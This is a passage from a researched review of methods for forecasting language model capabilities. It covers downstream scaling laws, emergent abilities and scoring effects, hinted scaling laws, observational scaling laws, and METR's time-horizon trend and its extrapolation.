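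They attribute the difference to errors compounding from one step to the next. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so the poorer fit may explain some of the difference.

Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy to fit. They used one training recipe and kept the mix of training data the same. When they trained a second set of models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general question answering still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A factor of 6.7 is also a modest extrapolation, since one trial run with 15% of the full budget is already that close.

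### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were far less optimistic. They re-examined an earlier scaling study of 46 tasks, plotting each task's score against the loss on held-out text. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly along the expected curve. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, followed no clear trend or fell as models improved.

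Changing the set-up could also change the trend:

- On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.
- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one set of models and rose smoothly in another. The two studies used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options.
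- BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged in the study with a wider range.

A test's answer key can also be wrong. The earlier study's software had incorrect labels for one test of social common sense, and Lourie, Hu and Cho left that test out of their comparison.

The results from Apple and New York University conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The 39% figure is the share of curves with a particular shape, not a measure of forecast error, so a task that follows an S-shaped curve counts as irregular even if a different formula would fit it well. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, dropped scores near chance and extrapolated a short way. A developer with a fixed recipe can probably forecast tests like those to within a few points. For a test chosen because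 it matters for safety, with no record of smooth improvement, the 39% figure is a better warning. Forecasting from small models that score near zero is a separate problem.

### Badly tuned small runs

Some unreliable forecasts may come from badly trained small models. Developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, before training, and a bad choice raises the final loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many combinations of these settings and tried to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model.

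| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate the law |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a developer does the same small amount of tuning at every size, the smallest models will tend to end up furthest from their best loss. That makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

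Models with 4 million parameters can be tuned thoroughly, because 65,536 training runs at that size take only as much compute as one run of a billion-parameter model, if data grows in proportion to size. Other choices of method mattered less. How researchers counted parameters made little difference, although lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the prediction by 98%.

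Even well-tuned runs can't support a very long extrapolation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the network's internal values. The small runs couldn't settle whether the two designs had the same irreducible loss. The design that did worse in the experiments would never catch up if they did, but would eventually overtake the other if each had its own.

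The 2026 experiments forecast loss and the reanalysis of 46 tasks concerned test scores, so better tuning doesn't overturn the reanalysis. *Small-Scale Experiments* itself cites the 39% figure. It avoids the problem by relying on the tendency of models trained on the same data to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. A developer comparing two architectures can then choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing what abilities come with it. This tendency doesn't hold when the data changes. A forecast of loss alone also isn't enough to tell whether a model will be able to do a particular dangerous task.

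### Forecasting from the start of a run

Hu and colleagues argue that no single formula can describe tasks that improve, level off or get worse. Their alternative, NeuNeu, is a small neural network that learns from past training runs how scores change. It takes a model's scores so far, the compute used between them and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts a range for the score at any later point in the run.

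NeuNeu was trained on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of new runs, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. Its 80% intervals were well calibrated, containing the true score 77.6% of the time. Given the start of two runs, it picked the one with the higher final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the conventional curve.

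Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the conventional curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but only NeuNeu received the new run's early scores. Those scores seem to matter most, since a version of NeuNeu that received only past scores achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Adding token probabilities supplied the rest, while adding the average loss to the scores gave no benefit.

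NeuNeu also did well on larger models from other families, including one that isn't a pure transformer, and on 13 tasks it hadn't seen in training. All the tests had a fixed set of answers to choose from, so its accuracy on tasks that require generated text is unknown. NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a training run to make a forecast, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to begin one. The developer can still use the forecast to decide whether to stop the run early, or to prepare for what the finished model might do.

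General-purpose language models can also make forecasts from a partial run. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model predicted the rest of a small run's loss curve from the first 20%. Its average error was 0.58 when given only the curve and 0.045 when also given the architecture, training settings and compute budget. Repeating the last observed loss gave an error of 1.24. These results come from a single run of a one-layer model.

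### What post-training changes

These laws mostly describe base models, while most people use models that have also had post-training. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training, so a forecast of the base model's average score would have worked for the released model too.

That is no longer a safe assumption for reasoning models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on one such model, describes reinforcement learning that kept raising performance over a long period. The gains were log-linear, so each doubling of this training added roughly the same amount. $N$ and $D$ do not account for this additional training. A forecast from pretraining compute alone will therefore probably be too low for a reasoning model on mathematics or code, and the gap will depend on how much reinforcement learning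 the developer does later.

Post-training also changes how a model answers test questions. A developer might forecast a base model's five-shot score when it gives only answers, then release a model that writes out long working first. The forecast could be correct for the base model but of little use to people using the released one. Krajewski and colleagues note that post-training can reshape accuracy and may require new formulas.

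One option is to give every model in the ladder the same post-training and fit a curve to the resulting scores. This would measure the right scores, but it assumes that small and large models benefit similarly from post-training. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a small model may have none on the hardest problems.

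## Why do some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and can they be foreseen?

A developer can forecast a larger model's score from small models only if the small models' scores differ. On a hard test, every small model may do no better than guessing, which leaves no trend to extend even if a larger model then does well.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. As training compute increases, scores stay near chance up to some point and then rise well above it. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters, while four- and five-digit sums needed the full 175 billion.

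A good cautionary case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues thought its design might be to blame and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change.

Better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

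### The objection from scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

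| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first improvement removes three of the five errors but raises the score by only 11 points, while the next two together remove fewer than two errors and raise it by about 80. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens in real answers aren't independent, but the approximation roughly matched what they saw in GPT-3's arithmetic.

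Researchers collected the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by how many edits would correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added test questions, and every model then scored above chance even with all-or-nothing scoring. A test of 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate of 0.1%, so some published scores of zero may only reflect tests with too few questions.

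BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier analysis found there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or the usual all-or-nothing rule for multiple-choice questions. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two rules are in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo provide better evidence. When they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score on the same tasks, the sudden jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

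Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell even among small models that scored near chance. But they called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tests, where there is no long answer to get right. The LaMDA result addresses this objection for some tests.

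A sudden jump in a model's score can matter even if the scoring method fully explains it. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so the pass-or-fail score is often the one that matters to a user or a safety team. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily under a finer one.

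The objection makes forecasting look more hopeful, since a developer could extend the smooth curve of per-token accuracy to predict the jump. This is difficult for long answers, because a small error in predicted per-token accuracy becomes a large error in the predicted share of fully correct answers. For a 100-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.990 gives 37% of whole answers right, and 0.995 gives 61%.

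### Loss thresholds

Some jumps persist even when the scoring is smoother. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

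On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model performed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores rose after that.

For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and still found the threshold. The Brier score supports their finding less strongly, because it was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has improved at the task.

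*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on artificial sequences. Models of different sizes developed abilities to recall earlier material at about the same loss, with one exception for the smallest model.

Once some model has crossed a threshold like this, a developer who keeps the same recipe can forecast the next model's loss and so predict whether that model will cross it too. But the figure of 2.2 depends on the text, tokenizer and architecture that Du and colleagues used, and developers can't use it to foresee an ability that no model has yet shown.

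### The luck of the training run

Chance can also produce a jump. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers usually train one model per size, so their charts don't show how much the result depends on the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump wherever a run in the bad group was followed by a run in the good group at the next size.

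The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring isn't the whole cause. There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer models never managed longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone with one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum.

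Pretraining a language model dozens of times was too expensive, so researchers took Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or higher. Guessing gets 25%, so the copies near 0% were failing to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a copy learned the format. Resetting two layers is also only a rough substitute for a new training run.

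Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They tested Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, on single prompts, such as a sequence of numbers that begins to repeat. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints, at a time that varied with the seed. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some of the smallest.

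They then recorded the attention patterns of 16 heads just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning where to attend seems to have been the main obstacle. The models were small and the tasks very simple, and harder abilities may have other obstacles.

Developers train a frontier model once, so they can't measure how much results vary between seeds at the size that matters most to them. However, larger models succeeded more reliably in both sets of experiments. Chance can distort a forecast most through its small runs, which take little enough compute to repeat.

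### Measuring very low success rates

A model that scores zero with one attempt per question may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a question until it has passed $r$ times, usually once or twice. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They stop after about 100,000 attempts.

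They assume that the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power law. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives a success rate of

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

for a model with $N$ parameters, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. OpenAI's law for HumanEval has much the same form. Hu, Liu and colleagues fitted one curve per question to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the average success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. For questions that the small models hardly ever passed, they also used the loss on a reference solution.

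| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (name the film from emojis) | Code and general text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the best of the four. Fitting one curve to each whole test gave errors of 9–21%. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the largest model in the fit. Still, Emoji Movie, which researchers had often cited as an emergent ability, improved steadily when measured finely enough.

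Other abilities improved faster than the law predicts. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks with deliberately unusual in-context patterns, and on five, improvement accelerated as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes never passed, so there was too little data to tell whether improvement accelerated there too.

If success on each step of a task follows the law, having many steps provably slows progress on the whole task relative to the law, because the hardest step eventually determines the overall rate. This contradicts a common explanation for emergence, which is that hard tasks have many steps. Progress could speed up if a model had two ways of doing the task, and the one that works worse in small models improved faster and took over. The only evidence for this explanation is that a curve based on it fits well. If it's right, a trend can fit the small models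 very closely and still lead to a forecast that is far too low.

PassUntil also needs tests that models almost never pass by guessing. Guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides the small differences between models that the method is meant to detect.

### Fine-tuning and expert solutions

Fine-tuning small models on a task can bring their scores above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in training or at a smaller size. More fine-tuning data moves that point further. They fitted

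$$\text{score}=A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E(D)$ is the loss at which scores start to rise. The other letters are fitted constants, with $B$ as the score before the rise. To forecast an ordinary few-shot test, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. When they left out the later checkpoints, the method still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two.

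An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that the ability would start to appear at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which Snell and colleagues converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a difference of 0.15 in loss means more than four times as many parameters. They couldn't check this forecast. The method is designed to predict when an ability starts to appear, and is much less useful for predicting how good later models will be.

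Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid both extra training and repeated attempts. They feed the model an expert's solution and compare its prediction at each token with what the expert wrote. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them. They calculate 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token is the model's top prediction, with rare tokens counting more.

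They used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. A weighted combination, tuned on four of the benchmarks and tested on the other two, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of 0.36. The best single measure, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54, so a good ranking depends on having scores from other benchmarks to tune the combination.

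A ranking doesn't show how well any model will do, but Patel and colleagues also made forecasts of accuracy during training. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, these had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test itself easier by degrees. They give the model a hint of adjustable strength $H$, where $H=0$ is the original test. There are three kinds of hint:

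- Truncation puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H=0.3$, the model gets the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but blanks out words at random. At $H=0.3$, 70% of the words are missing.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. At every token, this method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to those of the model being tested, so a high $H$ lets the teacher decide almost everything.

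For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't copy it. For logit mixing on GSM8K, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its context.

Accuracy rose smoothly with $H$, even for models that scored near zero without a hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted a single formula to every combination of model and hint strength:

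$$\text{accuracy}(C,H)=\max\Big(F,\;B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\Big)$$

$C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or, for released model families, of the number of parameters, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and $F$ is a floor for models that can't yet do the task. The formula adds the effects of scale and hints, so a given increase in hint strength can make up for a fixed decrease in $C$.

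As an example with invented constants, let $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=4$ and $\beta_3=-24$, with $A=1$ and $B=F=0$. A model trained with $10^{20}$ operations scores 1.8% without a hint. A hint of 0.25 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so a hint of 0.75 has the same effect as a thousandfold increase and raises the score to 27%. A model trained with $10^{23}$ operations would get the same 27% with no hint. The forecaster doesn't know beforehand how much compute a hint is equivalent to, but can estimate it from the small models because their hinted scores are well above zero.

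The main test used Delphi, Marin's ladder of base models, plus some extra training runs, and covered 12 compute budgets from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. On GSM8K without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest model scored 25.9%. With logit mixing and data from only the models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, the formula forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points, even though that model used a thousand times as much compute as the largest model in the forecast data.

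An ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to the same models' scores without hints, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Fitting the curve to just the three smallest models made the forecast too high. Many different curves fit scores near zero about equally well, so the forecast can be far too high or far too low. On AIME, an ordinary curve based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The forecast based on the same two models' scores with hints was off by 3 points.

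The GSM8K result depended on averaging over several seeds. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models, and the mean error was 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each compute budget, it was 10.2 points. They also report that the forecast stabilised once the fit included models with about 0.2% of the target's compute. The $10^{20}$ limit is 0.1% of the target's compute, so luck may have made the 3-point error a little smaller.

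Logit mixing requires a strong teacher that shares the tested model's tokenizer. For most model families, the forecast was instead the average of one made with truncation and one made with masking. Across the Delphi ladder and the released families, on GSM8K, AIME and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21-point error was easy to improve on, because the ordinary curve was based on almost no useful information. On Delphi, masking alone forecast too low and truncation alone too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

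The two-step method was also tested on Delphi, predicting the loss on worked solutions and then converting it to accuracy. When fitted only to the small models, it predicted almost zero accuracy for the largest model, which was 16–24 points too low. The second step had the same problem as the ordinary curve, because the small models' accuracies were all near zero.

Making a test easier doesn't always show which models are closer to success. The researchers considered a hint that simply gives the right answer with probability $H$. Every model that scores zero unaided would then score exactly $H$, so the hinted scores wouldn't distinguish between them. Part of a worked solution is a more useful hint because a better model can do more with the same part.

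All these forecasts concern models that already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how accuracy varied across whole families. A forecast registered before a training run, like Marin's for loss, would be a stronger test. Delphi was the only one of their five families designed as a ladder with a single data recipe, so it's unclear how much of the error for the other four comes from the method.

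Hints could be most valuable for agents, whose tests are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000–$5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, the 100,000 attempts that PassUntil allows for a single question would cost at least $300 million. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting the model finish it, but they haven't tried this, and they did not test any dangerous abilities.

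A hint has to come from a correct solution with readable reasoning. For Humanity's Last Exam, the solutions came from GPT-5.5, which was much stronger than the models being forecast. A developer working at the frontier has no stronger model to supply solutions, and the researchers expect suitable tests to become harder to build as models improve. Patel and colleagues' method also needs solutions, and fine-tuning needs examples of the task. PassUntil needs only a way to check answers, if the small models succeed often enough.

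All four methods also start from a test of a particular ability. A safety team can use hints to estimate when a model will pass an existing hacking test, but the team will get no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

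## What can be forecast from models that already exist?

Outsiders can rarely afford to train a ladder of models, and developers don't let them test a frontier model before its release. They can use the public record of finished models, which consists of benchmark scores, release dates and, for some models, an estimate of training compute. Unlike the models in a ladder, which share a training recipe, these models come from dozens of developers with different recipes.

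### Observational scaling laws

Some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others, so a single curve of scores against compute fits the public record badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by putting a few general factors between compute and the score they want to predict. Their method has four steps:

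1. Make a table of models and their scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce the eight scores to a few factors. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that keep as much as possible of the variation between models. Three sums kept about 97% of it, and the first alone kept nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, while the other two emphasise reasoning and programming.
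3. For each family $f$, fit a line from training compute $C_m$ to the factors $S_m$ of each model $m$.
4. Fit one S-shaped curve, shared by all families, from the factors to the target score.

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \text{score}_m\approx\sigma(\beta\cdot S_m+\alpha)$$

The other letters are fitted constants, and $\theta_f$ measures how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first factor by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT. Within each family, the points lay close to a straight line.

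Ruan and colleagues then convert each model's factors into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well. On a word-unscrambling test, their curve gives a score of 11% for the equivalent of $10^{23}$ operations, 47% for $10^{24}$ and 87% for $10^{25}$. To someone who tested only three or four models in that range, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

To test the method, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square, calculated from their published figures) on four tests that researchers had called emergent.

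| Test | Error using compute alone | Error using the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

For the two arithmetic tests, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and left GSM8K out of the benchmark table. With the usual limit, so many of the weaker models were already close to perfect that the forecast was trivial.

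Agent tests gave similar results. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, on two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores with typical errors of 1.5 and 6 points. Programming scores counted heavily in both forecasts. The test sets were very small, though, and the best scores on both benchmarks were below 50%.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves still predicted performance well, which is better evidence than a test on held-out models that were already public when the curves were fitted.

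Even these forecasts used the new models' own scores on the standard benchmarks. The method is therefore best at predicting an expensive or unusual test from cheap ones after a model comes out. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would require its planned compute and its family's line, which a new family doesn't have. The equations also don't account for contamination, which could raise the benchmark scores without raising the target score.

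### What a given amount of compute can reach

A company planning a model may care more about the best result it could realistically get for its budget than about the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate that best result from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve, which they call the capability boundary, to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Only 2% of models at a given level of compute should score above it.

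| Benchmark | Attainable score at $10^{24}$ operations | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

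Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because only 2% of models were expected to beat the boundary and a two-point error can mean that twice as many did. The test periods were only three months long. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute and gave every model the same limit.

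The better evidence for stability comes from another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all of the best scores except in mathematics, where the boundary rose mainly among models with the most compute.

In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the increase comes from compute, since developers now train models of that size on far more text. But base models score well below the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 and close to it on MMLU-Pro, so better post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two gains. A table of attainable scores therefore goes out of date fastest for the abilities that post-training improves most.

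### Capability indices

Other forecasters ignore compute and plot ability against release date. Models soon reach the top score on each benchmark, so forecasters who want to plot more than a year or two need a scale that still works after that.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single number. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, to estimate the benchmark difficulties and model abilities that best reproduce the observed scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models link those benchmarks. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting number has no natural meaning. No one can tell from a ten-point rise which tasks a model can now do.

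The index can still show whether progress is speeding up. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

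### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability in a unit that people understand, the time a skilled human needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Nguyen and Fithian describe the version that METR used in early 2026, which had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

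Each model then attempts the tasks several times. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, METR fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

for each model. The 50% time horizon is the length at which $p$ is one half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=0.75$, for example, the horizon is $2^8$ or 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model has an 80% chance only on tasks of up to about 71 minutes, so a 50% horizon says little about the length of task someone could safely delegate.

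This fit does not use release dates. The doubling time comes from plotting the resulting horizons against release dates, so the steady exponential growth is an observation that the method did not guarantee.

To a large extent, models can do some tasks of a given length and can't do others, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

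They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length on tasks longer than those METR has tried.

Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring frontier models. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. A plausible systematic error in those times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every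 variation. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would change the slope.

### Extending the trend

The doubling time has shortened. METR originally put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

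The choice of doubling time makes a large difference even one year ahead:

$$27\times2^{12/3.6}\approx270\text{ hours},\qquad 27\times2^{12/7}\approx90\text{ hours}$$

The forecast is nearly seven 40-hour weeks of human work at the recent rate and just over two at the older one. After two years, the gap widens, with forecasts of about 2,700 hours at the recent rate and 290 at the older one. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress at the recent rate, so the growth rate matters more than the exact starting point in a forecast of more than a few months.

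One published forecast shows how hard it is to judge success. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative.

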